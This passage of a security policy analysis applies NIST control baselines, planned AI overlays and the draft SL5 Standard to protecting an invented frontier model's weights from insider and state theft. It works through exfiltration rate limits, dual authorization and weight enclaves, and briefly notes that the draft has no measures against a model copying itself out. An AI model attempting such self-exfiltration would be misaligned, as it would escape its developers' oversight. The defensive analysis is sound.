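Most of these assumptions fit a frontier developer. Finished weights stay valuable for much longer than a few weeks, and many researchers who use a cluster don't need to copy the models on it. The fourth assumption fits less well, because a training cluster does one specialized job. The last may not hold for a small company, since NIST acknowledges that small businesses may not have staff dedicated to all the necessary security work. If an assumption is wrong, some controls in the baseline may not apply.

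NIST then lists five assumptions that the baselines do not address. Two are that "insider threats exist within organizations" and that advanced persistent threats do too. An advanced persistent threat is a skilled, well-funded attacker, often working for a government, that pursues the same target over a long period. The other three concern classified information, information that needs special protection under a law or policy, and communication between systems in different security domains. If any of the five applies, NIST says the organization will probably need additional controls.

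For frontier weights, the first two plainly apply. Any company could have a disloyal employee, and a copy of a leading model would be worth a great deal to a foreign government. A developer that has found no such attacker on its network has only weak evidence that none is there, because these attackers work hard to stay hidden, and waiting for proof could mean waiting until after the theft.

The high baseline still does some good against both. Extra monitoring of administrators may catch a disloyal one, and all three baselines include training on insider threats. But several of the most relevant controls in NIST's catalogue are in no baseline at all:

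- **SC-7(10)** is for preventing exfiltration, which means the unauthorized removal of data.
- **AC-3(2)** requires two people to approve a sensitive action.
- **SI-4(18)** is for spotting hidden attempts to send data out of the system.
- **RA-10** has staff search for intruders who have already got past the other defenses.

A developer could implement all 370 controls in the high baseline without implementing any of these four. NIST has a control for an insider threat program, but keeps it separate from the baselines because it applies to the whole organization. An assessor who checked only one system against the high baseline might never ask about it.

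Some developers have gone beyond the baseline in these respects. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025), a guide from the University of California, Berkeley, reports that Anthropic's security practices in 2023 required several people to authorize access to its frontier model systems. It also notes that several developers promised the White House that year that they would set up insider threat detection programs for unreleased weights. These policies and promises don't show how well the measures worked.

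Barrett and colleagues also note that RAND mentions standards for high-impact systems as one part of Security Level 4, the level meant to stop most government hacking operations. A developer that had implemented the high baseline would therefore still need to do more to reach that level.

### Controls for outages that may not matter

A system rated high only for confidentiality gets the same baseline as one rated high for confidentiality, integrity and availability. For example, the separate system for Model 3 is rated high for confidentiality and integrity but low for availability, because the model has not yet launched. The developer must still start with the high baseline's controls for contingency planning, which covers preparing for disruptions and recovering from them. The low baseline has 6 controls and enhancements in this family, the moderate baseline has 23, and the high baseline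 has 35. Model 3's system therefore starts with 29 more contingency planning controls and enhancements than it would if the developer could choose them based on availability alone.

Twelve of the 35 items appear only in the high baseline. Among other things, the developer would have to keep a second processing site ready for use, arrange backup telecommunications through a separate provider, and send backup data to another storage site. At least four more high-only items in other families mainly concern availability. They cover backup power, automatic fire suppression, water leaks, and access to encrypted information after someone loses a key. These 16 are about a fifth of the 83 items that the high baseline adds.

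The cost could be substantial. The earlier estimate of a training run used 50,000 chips at $2 an hour each. A standby site of the same size would cost:

50,000 × $2 × 24 = $2.4 million a day

The developer could plan for something much smaller, because NIST lets each organization decide which operations must resume and how quickly. But even a small standby site might need its own copy of the weights, and every extra copy adds to the risk of theft.

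NIST justifies grouping the controls this way by saying that the three objectives depend on one another and that a compromise of one usually affects the others. This reasoning is convincing for break-ins, because an intruder who gains control of a storage cluster can probably copy, alter or delete the weights. A clean backup helps with alteration and deletion. The reasoning is less convincing for fires and power failures, which can stop a system without revealing anything on it.

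The developer can remove some of these controls when it tailors the baseline, but it has to justify each removal to the responsible official.

### How national security systems differ

The government avoids much of this problem on its national security systems. The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) sets the rules for them in its instruction CNSSI 1253, *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (July 2022 edition).

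These systems also get a low, moderate or high level for each objective, but CNSS does not reduce the three levels to one. Instead, it links each control to the objectives it serves and the levels at which it is needed. For the storage cluster's category of {HIGH, HIGH, MODERATE}, the two methods work like this:

FIPS 200: the high baseline, because the highest of the three levels is high

CNSSI 1253: controls for high confidentiality + controls for high integrity + controls for moderate availability, counting each control once

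Rating three objectives at one of three levels each gives 27 possible categories. CNSSI 1253 assigns each category its own starting set of controls, while FIPS 200 groups the 27 categories into three baselines.

A control that serves two objectives stays on the list if either one requires it. Backups, for example, help after tampering as well as after an outage, so a high integrity rating might require a backup control that a moderate availability rating would not. The storage cluster would lose only the controls that serve availability alone and are needed only at the high level. Even if all 16 of the availability controls needed only at that level were dropped, the list would be only about 4% shorter than NIST's high baseline. The method would shorten the list more for Model 3's own system, where availability is low and up to 29 contingency planning controls could be dropped.

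The CNSS method takes more work because staff have to check each control against three ratings. Mistakes in individual ratings also matter more. Suppose a developer wrongly rates availability low for a model that hospitals depend on. If confidentiality is high, the high-water mark will bring in the missing availability controls anyway, but under CNSSI 1253 the system could start without them.

CNSS's 2014 edition also differed from NIST's baselines in its assumptions about attackers. The committee assumed that organizations running national security systems had insider threats, and that advanced persistent threats were targeting these organizations and might already be inside. It added controls to address both, so a national security system could start with a longer list than NIST's, despite having fewer controls for availability.

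A private developer could still compare CNSSI 1253's controls for high confidentiality and integrity with NIST's high baseline, and consider adding any that the baseline lacks. The developer could also use the instruction's separate availability ratings to help justify removing controls that a system does not need.

### NIST's planned overlays for AI

NIST is working on a set of overlays, or ready-made adjustments to its controls, for AI. It published a concept paper in August 2025. In an outline the following January, NIST (2026) proposed five volumes:

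| Volume | Subject |
|---|---|
| NISTIR 8605 | Overview and methodology |
| NISTIR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI |
| NISTIR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI |
| NISTIR 8605C | Security controls for AI developers |
| NISTIR 8605D | Using AI agents, alone or in groups |

The third overlay, 8605C, matters most for frontier weights. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, it would connect the control catalogue to two other NIST publications. One is the guide to secure AI software development by Booth and colleagues, which recommends protecting model weights. The other is a draft on managing the risk that people will misuse powerful models. Developers could use the overlay to identify which of NIST's existing controls to use for each purpose.

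In January, NIST planned to publish drafts of the overview and the predictive AI volume by the end of June 2026. It planned to release the other drafts through 2026 and 2027 and finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. But when NIST updated the project's page on October 20, the page listed nothing newer than the January outline, so the developer volume had no public draft.

The October update changed the project's name, which had been "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* explains that an executive order of September 29 directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST did not alter its older documents, so anyone looking for the overlays may need to search for both names. The new name does not indicate how capable or dangerous a model is, and the project still covers ordinary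 predictive systems, including ones that screen job applications.

### Whether AI should start at moderate or high

In the January outline, NIST assumed that an organization had rated its AI system moderate and had already implemented the moderate baseline. NIST said in a footnote that it intended to revisit this assumption after a workshop and written comments. It also invited people to suggest other ways of deciding which controls an organization already had.

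Moderate is a reasonable assumption for the outline's two examples, a company using AI to predict when equipment will fail and an employer using it to screen résumés. Many systems of this kind would rate moderate, and starting with the high baseline would be wasteful. Assuming a common starting point also keeps the overlay short, because NIST can concentrate on controls that address AI's particular risks.

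But NIST planned to put the assumption in the overview volume, where it would apply to the whole series, including the volume for developers. Some developers hold weights that a thief could use to kill people. If NIST kept the assumption there, the overlay would start those developers with too weak a set of controls.

Barrett and colleagues offer some support for starting higher. Their advice concerns the confidentiality and integrity of "proprietary or unreleased" weights, which would include those behind a commercial chatbot. They say that, as a general guideline, developers should implement NIST's Cybersecurity Framework or an approximate equivalent. The options they list include the high-impact baseline and SP 800-172, a set of enhanced requirements for protecting controlled unclassified information.

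The advice lets a developer choose the high baseline, the Cybersecurity Framework, or SP 800-172. This is weaker than recommending the high baseline to every developer, because the three options are not equally demanding. The Cybersecurity Framework describes the results an organization should aim for and lets it choose the controls, so two companies could both follow it and have very different defenses. NIST wrote SP 800-172 with advanced persistent threats in mind, so it may be more useful than the high baseline against a foreign government.

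NIST and the Berkeley researchers therefore disagree less than they seem to. NIST's first overlay is for organizations that use predictive AI, while the Berkeley advice is for companies that build general-purpose models. Their dispute is about developers, who can sensibly use the rating procedure to choose a baseline. A developer whose weights rate high should start with the high baseline, and one whose closed model rates moderate can start with the moderate baseline. The appropriate starting point varies between AI systems, and can vary between models at the same company.

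NIST's early list of controls for the predictive AI overlay shows why a developer with a high-impact system should use an overlay in addition to the high baseline, not instead of it. The list, which NIST calls incomplete, includes three items that otherwise appear only in the high baseline: penetration testing, separate test environments, and an automatic response to tampering. It also includes the control for preventing exfiltration, which the high baseline lacks. But it leaves out developer screening and the extra monitoring of privileged users. If the developer overlay is similar, a company that combined it with the moderate baseline would gain one of the most important controls for weights but miss others.

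NIST could fix the problem by having developers apply the overlay to whichever baseline matches their rating. It could also write the developer volume as a complete set of controls, since an overlay does not have to build on a baseline. A complete set would let NIST assume from the start that insiders and governments will try to steal the weights, but it would take longer to write, and a developer with only older or less dangerous models might find it excessive.

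## Tailoring the high baseline for an AI developer

Tailoring adapts NIST's general list of controls to one system. An organization decides which controls its systems can share, drops those that do not apply, finds substitutes for those it cannot carry out, fills in the details the catalogue leaves open, and adds whatever the baseline lacks. For a frontier developer, the additions matter most because the high baseline omits several of the controls that would be most effective at stopping someone from copying the weights.

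Model 3, the unreleased coding agent from the earlier example, can serve for every step. Suppose its separate system is a cluster of 50,000 chips, on which the developer still trains the model and also runs it for 300 of its own researchers. Another system, a vault, holds the master backup. The cluster has the same category as before:

SC Model 3 cluster = {(confidentiality, HIGH), (integrity, HIGH), (availability, LOW)}

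Tailoring therefore starts with all 370 controls and enhancements in the high baseline. This example uses NIST's actual controls, but the cluster, its staff and its traffic are invented.

### Sharing controls between systems

A common control is one that several systems inherit from a single provider, inside or outside the company. Security guards, staff training and background checks are obvious candidates. NIST points out that sharing a control spreads its cost over many systems and often protects them more consistently than separate teams would.

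The owner of each system still has to judge whether the shared control is strong enough for that system. Suppose the developer built its company login service for moderate-impact work. The Model 3 cluster could not inherit that service as is, because an intruder who took it over could impersonate the engineers. The developer could upgrade the service for everyone or give the cluster its own. It could also use what NIST calls a hybrid control, in which the company's service checks a person's identity and the cluster also requires a hardware key.

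If a cloud company owns the building, the developer inherits its locks, guards and cameras. NIST expects the provider of a common control to share its current assessment results, so the contract should give the developer access to them.

### Removing what does not apply

The next step, which NIST calls scoping, is to decide which controls apply and to which parts of the system. Some of these decisions are easy. The control on publicly accessible content does not apply because the cluster has no public website. Automatic screen locks apply to the engineers' workstations but not to the chips.

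The developer should keep wireless intrusion detection even if its cluster has no wireless network. Under NIST's guidance, controls for a specific technology apply only if the organization uses or needs that technology. But this control is also meant to detect unauthorized devices, and a small transmitter hidden in a server rack is one way to get data out of the server room.

The largest group of controls that could be removed supports only availability. NIST lists 39 such controls and enhancements, compared with 10 for confidentiality alone and 7 for integrity alone. The high baseline contains 35 of the 39, and the low baseline contains none. An organization may cut them back to match the system's availability level before the high-water mark was applied, but only if a risk assessment supports the change and the change does not weaken the protection of information that the system's security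 depends on.

The cluster's availability level is low, so all 35 are candidates:

| Group | Number | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standby processing site | 5 | Remove | An outage only delays research, and a standby site would need another copy of the weights |
| Backup telecommunications | 5 | Remove | No customer depends on the cluster |
| Separate storage site for backups | 4 | Keep, using the vault | The company would still want its model after a fire |
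| Power, fire and water protection | 7 | Keep | They protect staff and expensive equipment |
| Contingency plans, exercises, recovery and maintenance | 14 | Decide one by one | Some are cheap, and some help after tampering |

The chips would cost about $1.5 billion at $30,000 each, so the developer would want fire suppression however the information on them was rated. In the last group, one enhancement requires separate storage for backups of critical software and other security-related information. The developer should keep it, because an intruder who altered the weights might also delete the logs needed to work out how it was done.

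NIST's list of 39 controls omits three that might look like availability measures, so a low availability rating is not enough to justify removing them. These three require the organization to test its backups, encrypt them, and keep information available if someone loses an encryption key. Keeping the backup encryption requirement makes sense for model weights, since an unencrypted backup would be as useful to a thief as the original.

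The removals last only as long as the low rating. If the launch of Model 3 raised the cluster's availability level to moderate, 20 of the 35 would apply again, including most of the requirements for a standby site. The developer can't build such a site in a week, so it should plan for this well before the launch.

Confidentiality and integrity offer no similar savings here, because both are high.

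### Finding substitutes

When a developer cannot sensibly carry out a control but still needs its protection, it can use a compensating control instead. The links between chips will probably need one. The high baseline requires encryption of transmitted data, but thousands of chips exchange results constantly during training, and their links may not support encryption or may run more slowly with it. If encryption slowed training by 3%, it would add about $4 million to the cost of the $140 million training run estimated earlier.

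NIST wants organizations to look for substitutes in its catalogue first. The catalogue has a physical alternative called a protected distribution system, which none of the baselines include. The developer would run the cables through hardened or alarmed conduits so that nobody could tap them unnoticed.

The developer would have to explain why it could not use encryption and why the conduits give comparable protection. It would also have to assess and accept the remaining risk. For example, the conduits do little to stop a technician who is allowed to open them, so the developer might require two people to be present during repairs. The substitute should be temporary, ending with an event such as the arrival of chips that can encrypt their links at full speed.

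### Least privilege

Many controls contain blanks for the organization to fill in, such as how often to do something or which equipment to include. The chosen value becomes a permanent part of the control, so an assessor can hold the organization to it. Other controls have no blanks but still need a good deal of interpretation.

**AC-6, least privilege**, is one of these. It requires an organization to give people, and programs acting for them, only the access they need for their assigned work. The moderate and high baselines both include it. For the cluster, the developer could define three kinds of access:

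| Access | People who have it |
|---|---|
| Send requests to the model and read its answers | All 300 researchers |
| Submit approved code that runs on the weights | 40 training engineers |
| Copy or move the weight files | 6 custodians |

Tailoring the baseline depends mostly on the difference between using a model and holding its weights. Nearly everyone at the company can do their job without opening a weight file, so a thief who stole a typical researcher's password could use the model but not take its weights.

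The 40 engineers are harder to restrict. A training job has to read the weights, so an engineer who can put any code into a job can make it copy the weights elsewhere, regardless of file permissions. The developer therefore also has to control the code, for instance by having a second engineer review it and by configuring the cluster to run only code with a valid digital signature.

This would slow the engineers down. An engineer who used to log in to a failing machine and try fixes until one worked would have to change the code, wait for a review and restart the job. The developer could reduce the delay by providing a practice cluster that holds only a small, harmless model. Engineers could experiment there freely and send code for review once it worked.

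The baseline also includes a periodic review of people's access but leaves the frequency for the developer to set. A monthly review would be reasonable for the custodians and engineers, plus an immediate review whenever one of them changes teams. Research projects often last only a few months, and without these reviews people would keep access they no longer needed.

### Protection at rest

**SC-28, protection of information at rest**, requires an organization to specify which stored information it will protect and to protect that information's confidentiality, integrity, or both. The moderate and high baselines include this control and an enhancement that requires encryption.

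The developer should choose both objectives and name the information broadly. The term "model weights" could leave out the temporary files that a job writes when it crashes, or the compressed copies that researchers make for quick tests. A better value would be "all complete or partial copies of Model 3's weights, including checkpoints, compressed versions, temporary files and backups".

The encryption itself should cost little time. A checkpoint holds the weights and the extra numbers that the training program needs to resume, and could take up 12 terabytes for a model with a trillion weights. If 1,000 servers each encrypted 2 gigabytes a second, they would need six seconds:

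12,000 GB ÷ (1,000 × 2 GB per second) = 6 seconds

Researchers would notice the handling of keys more. They could no longer copy a checkpoint to an ordinary disk and load it on any machine, because only approved machines would receive the decryption key.

How well encryption protects the weights depends on where the developer keeps the key. If the key sits in a file on the same storage server as the weights, an intruder can take both. SC-28(3), an enhancement that requires protected storage for keys, is in none of the baselines, so the developer should add it and choose the hardware key store option.

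SC-28 does not cover the weights while the chips are using them. The chips have to work on decrypted weights, so a thief who controls a running server may be able to read them from memory.

### Prevention of exfiltration

The next two controls are not in the high baseline. NIST calls adding controls "supplementing" the baseline. **SC-7(10), prevent exfiltration**, requires the organization to prevent people from removing information without permission and to test whether they can, at intervals it chooses.

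*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft set of controls for stopping the most capable governments, recommends a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Because the weight files are so large, the limit makes stealing them slow, and it does not depend on detecting the theft, as monitoring software does. The draft does not specify a rate, because the right one depends on the model and the attacker.

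For the Model 3 cluster, the developer would start with the smallest copy that a thief would find useful. Suppose the model has a trillion weights. Stored at 16 bits each, they take up 2 terabytes, but a thief who controlled the cluster could compress them to 4 bits each before sending them:

smallest useful copy = 1 trillion × 4 bits = 500 GB

The developer then decides how long a theft should take. If it expects the model to be obsolete in two years, the limit is:

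maximum outbound rate = 500 GB ÷ 2 years ≈ 7.9 kilobytes per second

The six-month test in the Commerce Department's abandoned export rule would have allowed about four times the limit of 7.9 kilobytes per second. The limit has to apply to all outbound links combined, because four separate links at that rate would let the weight file out in six months.

A thief would also have to share the connection with legitimate traffic. If researchers used 60% of the capacity, a thief using the remaining 40% would need five years.

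Such a limit would still let researchers receive plenty of text, because text is very compact. The cluster could send out about 685 megabytes a day, or 2.3 megabytes for each of the 300 researchers. That is roughly 400,000 words each, more than anyone could read in a day.

Other work would suffer badly. Interpretability researchers, who study how a model reaches its answers, record its internal calculations. If Model 3 has 100 layers and produces 16,384 numbers in each layer for every token it processes, a full record takes up:

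100 × 16,384 × 2 bytes ≈ 3.3 megabytes per token

The whole company's daily allowance would then cover about 200 tokens, or 150 words. These researchers would have to run their analysis inside the cluster and send out only the results. Thiergart and colleagues recommend this approach for any work that needs a lot of data. They also suggest removing the model's written-out reasoning before its answers cross the boundary.

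The limit would not work for a popular public service. If customers received a trillion tokens a day, at about 4 bytes each, the service would have to send out 4 terabytes a day. At that rate a thief could remove the 500-gigabyte copy in three hours. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the weights are much larger than the necessary output, and say that a developer needs other controls if they are not. Model 3's limit would therefore have to change when the model launched.

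A slow connection also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a memory card, or a rival from using the model's answers to train its own. The daily allowance of 685 megabytes is enough for about 170 million tokens of answers. The developer would need to search people and equipment leaving the building and watch for unusual patterns of requests.

The developer might set the test interval at three months and also test after any change to the network. Testers could try to remove a dummy file the size of the weights, first over the network and then by carrying it out on a drive, because a network test alone would do little to check the controls on drives and doors.

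### Dual authorization

**AC-3(2), dual authorization**, requires two authorized people to approve certain commands or actions before the system carries them out. The organization chooses which ones. This control isn't in any of the baselines either, although it is one of the most direct protections against a disloyal employee.

The developer should apply it to rare actions that could lose or corrupt the model:

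- exporting weights from the cluster, over the network or on a drive
- releasing a key that decrypts them
- raising the outbound limit
- giving someone custodian access
- replacing the version of the model that the company plans to launch
- deleting a backup from the vault

Thiergart and colleagues want at least one custodian to take part in every such operation on the weights. They prefer technical enforcement, such as a key split between two people, to a rule that staff could ignore. The developer also has to protect the approval software, because an administrator who could edit it alone could carry out these operations without a second person's approval.

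NIST suggests rotating the approvers, which makes it harder for two people to arrange a theft together. It also asks organizations to consider whether waiting for a second approval could be dangerous when they need to act immediately. One person should be able to disconnect the cluster during an attack, even if reconnecting it requires two approvals.

The effect on research depends almost entirely on the length of the list. If the six actions came up five times a day and each approval took 15 minutes, the second approvers would spend 75 minutes a day on them. Suppose the developer instead required a second approval for every one of 2,000 daily jobs, at two minutes each:

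2,000 × 2 minutes ≈ 67 hours a day

That is full-time work for more than eight people. They would probably stop reading the requests carefully, making the control weaker as well as more expensive. Routine jobs are better left to code review, where engineers can approve a program once and run it many times.

### Recording the reasons

NIST requires an organization to account for every control in its baseline. If the organization removes one, it records the reason in the system's security plan, and the responsible officials approve the decision. The plan should also specify anything a control leaves vague, such as which machines may receive the key to the weights.

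An organization may consider cost, schedule and performance, but NIST does not let it remove controls "arbitrarily". Each decision needs a sound rationale and an explicit judgment about risk. The organization should not remove a control that a law or regulation requires.

A developer may tailor the baseline to fit what it already does. The resulting plan could look complete because every control has an entry, but the reasons given will be based on the company's habits and only a little on the risk.

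| Decision | Weak reason | Reason a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| No standby site | The company has never needed one | Availability is low, no customer uses the cluster, and another site would need another copy of the weights |
| Outbound limit | It is just above last month's peak traffic | The smallest useful copy would take two years to leave |
| No encryption between chips | It would slow down training | The links do not support it, and alarmed conduits protect the cables until the developer replaces the chips |

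The second row shows the risk of choosing a limit for convenience. If last month's peak was 1 gigabyte per second and the developer set the limit there, the company could report that it had a limit, but the entire 500-gigabyte copy could still leave in under nine minutes.

A reviewer should also look at the pattern of changes. A plan with 60 removals and no additions is suspicious for a system that foreign governments want to break into. A temporary exception that the company has renewed three times is also suspicious, as are justifications that staff wrote after the cluster was running.

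Substitutes deserve particular attention because a company can label something it was already doing a compensating control. For example, the Department of Veterans Affairs cited extra privacy controls for its medical records platform, but these did not include the high-level controls that auditors had found missing.

None of these signs proves bad faith, because a company that has protected its weights well for years may need few changes. A useful test is whether the written reason would convince someone who didn't know what the company was already doing.

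### The SL5 Standard

The additions so far would make theft harder, but they would not stop a foreign government that gave the operation top priority. RAND's SL5 is meant to stop that attacker, and the *SL5 Standard* is an attempt to work out what a developer would have to build to meet it. The standard comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, whose technical group includes security engineers from frontier developers. The contributors it thanks include senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, though they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

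Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft, version 0.1 from March 2026, as an overlay on NIST's catalogue so that companies already using NIST's controls could see what was different. It covers 43 controls and enhancements in 10 families. NIST's high baseline already includes 21 of them, and the draft mostly adds detail or stricter values to those. Of the other 22, one comes from NIST's separate guide to supply chain security.

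Those 43 are far from complete. The finished overlay will build on Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's requirements for cloud services that handle information classified up to secret. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to arrange, such as secure buildings and special chips.

Its central idea is the weight enclave, a set of machines with direct access to the most sensitive models. Each enclave sits inside a larger private network with no connection to the outside world. Training, fine-tuning and interpretability work on these models happen inside the enclave, which runs only software the company has tested and signed. Engineers may not write and run code there interactively. Riskier experiments, including ones the models design, run in confined environments elsewhere on the private network.

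The draft also tightens physical security:

- Only people with the highest of five internal clearance levels may enter the secure areas without an escort, and two of them must be there at all times.
- Nobody may bring in wireless devices.
- Shielded racks weaken electronic signals from the enclave's machines by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion in power, so that a spy outside cannot read them.
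- Two encryption devices from different manufacturers protect each network link between buildings, in case one has a hidden flaw.

Moving Model 3 into an enclave would fit its present use well, because only the company's own researchers need it. But the private network has no public connections, so the developer could not serve customers from it after the planned launch. It would need another copy of the weights on an ordinary inference cluster, and that copy would be the easier one to steal. The draft's main use case is a company whose models do AI research internally, and such a company may never offer its most valuable model to customers.

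An enclave would also make it hard to train one model at several sites. Each enclave has to fit in a single facility, and any transfer above the outbound limit has to travel on encrypted drives. At Model 3's limit, sending all 2 terabytes of weights over the network would take eight years. Sites that train a model together normally exchange updates far more often than a courier could deliver them. Thiergart and colleagues suggest exchanging drives once a day for some kinds of training, but they call the idea speculative and say that training across sites may be infeasible.

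The draft has other acknowledged gaps. It is unclear whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help. No reliable method exists for detecting malicious training data from a skilled attacker. Current chips don't provide all the protection that the draft requires, and stopping an intruder from combining permitted operations to leak data may be difficult. A company's own security chief would certify its buildings, which may be less convincing than a government inspection. The draft also contains no measures specifically for a model that tries to copy itself out, although many of its defenses against governments would help.

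The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. That may be too late for automated research, the situation that worries the task force most. Anthropic has already announced meeting its company-wide threshold for automated research, although security assessments reportedly placed the company at or below level 3. Chip manufacturers need to know about new security features before they finish a design, so a developer that waits until it needs SL5 will probably have to do without some of the hardware features.

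### Two NIST documents that start from moderate

NIST has published its own enhanced requirements for information that skilled attackers are likely to target. *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information*, better known as SP 800-172 (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026), is written for contractors and other organizations outside the government that hold such information in connection with a critical program or a high value asset. Federal agencies choose which requirements to put in a contract, but a developer with no such contract could use the list voluntarily.

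In their September draft, Ross and Pillitteri (2025) explain that the requirements assume a skilled attacker may get in despite the best defenses. Organizations should therefore limit what an intruder can do, detect the intrusion, and keep working while they recover. The first requirement is dual authorization. Others include using decoy systems to attract intruders and regularly restoring machines to a known clean state. Ross and Pillitteri recommend a balanced selection, because a company that only strengthened its outer defenses would have little protection once an attacker got past them.

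The draft assumes that the information is rated at least moderate and that the organization already meets SP 800-171, an easier set of requirements that NIST derived from the moderate baseline. Some of the enhanced requirements restore moderate controls that SP 800-171 leaves out. The Model 3 cluster would already have most of these from the high baseline. The developer should therefore use SP 800-172 as a source of extra controls, not as a replacement for the high baseline. NIST released the final version on May 13, 2026, with expanded requirements on access, network segmentation, asset management and supply chains.

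NIST's overlay for high-performance computing, SP 800-234, is closer to the cluster's technology. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026), who include staff from several national laboratories and the Defense Department, wrote it for supercomputers, including those that train AI models. It adapts 60 controls to machines for which speed is essential, which could help a developer decide how to carry out a control without slowing down thousands of chips.

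But this overlay also builds on the moderate baseline, as NIST has so far assumed its planned AI overlays will. That baseline is reasonable for supercomputers that do ordinary science. A developer that applied the overlay to the Model 3 cluster without checking the baseline would miss the 83 items that the high baseline adds, including closer monitoring of administrators.

| Document | Status | Starting point | What it adds for the cluster |
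|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-172, Revision 3 | Final, May 2026 | SP 800-171, with information rated at least moderate | Ways to limit and detect an intruder who has got in |
| SP 800-234 | Final, May 2026 | Moderate baseline | Advice on securing very fast computers |
| *SL5 Standard* | Early draft, March 2026 | Impact Level 6 | Weight enclaves, secure buildings and chip requirements |

The three documents are compatible because they all draw on NIST's catalogue. The developer could keep the high baseline, use SP 800-234 to fit it to the hardware, and take controls against intruders from SP 800-172. It could then use the *SL5 Standard* to decide what to build into its next data center. If two documents give different values for the same control, the developer should normally use the stricter value, and record the reason whenever it doesn't.

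### The cost to research

Thiergart and colleagues do not estimate what an enclave would cost or how much it would slow research. A developer can make a rough estimate of its own. Suppose the restrictions cost each of the 300 researchers half an hour a day:

300 × 0.5 hours = 150 hours a day, or about 19 full-time researchers

If each researcher cost the company $500,000 a year, the lost time would be worth about $9 million a year. A full-size standby site, which the developer removed from its plan, would cost about $9 million in four days.

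The comparison is favorable partly because it counts only the cost of working hours. If the restrictions delayed Model 3 by a month, the developer could lose far more in sales, and a competitor might launch first. The delay would also vary between teams. People who only ask the model questions would hardly notice the enclave, while interpretability researchers might have to rebuild most of their tools. Before committing to a building, the developer could move one team of each kind onto a trial enclave for a month and measure how much work they finished.
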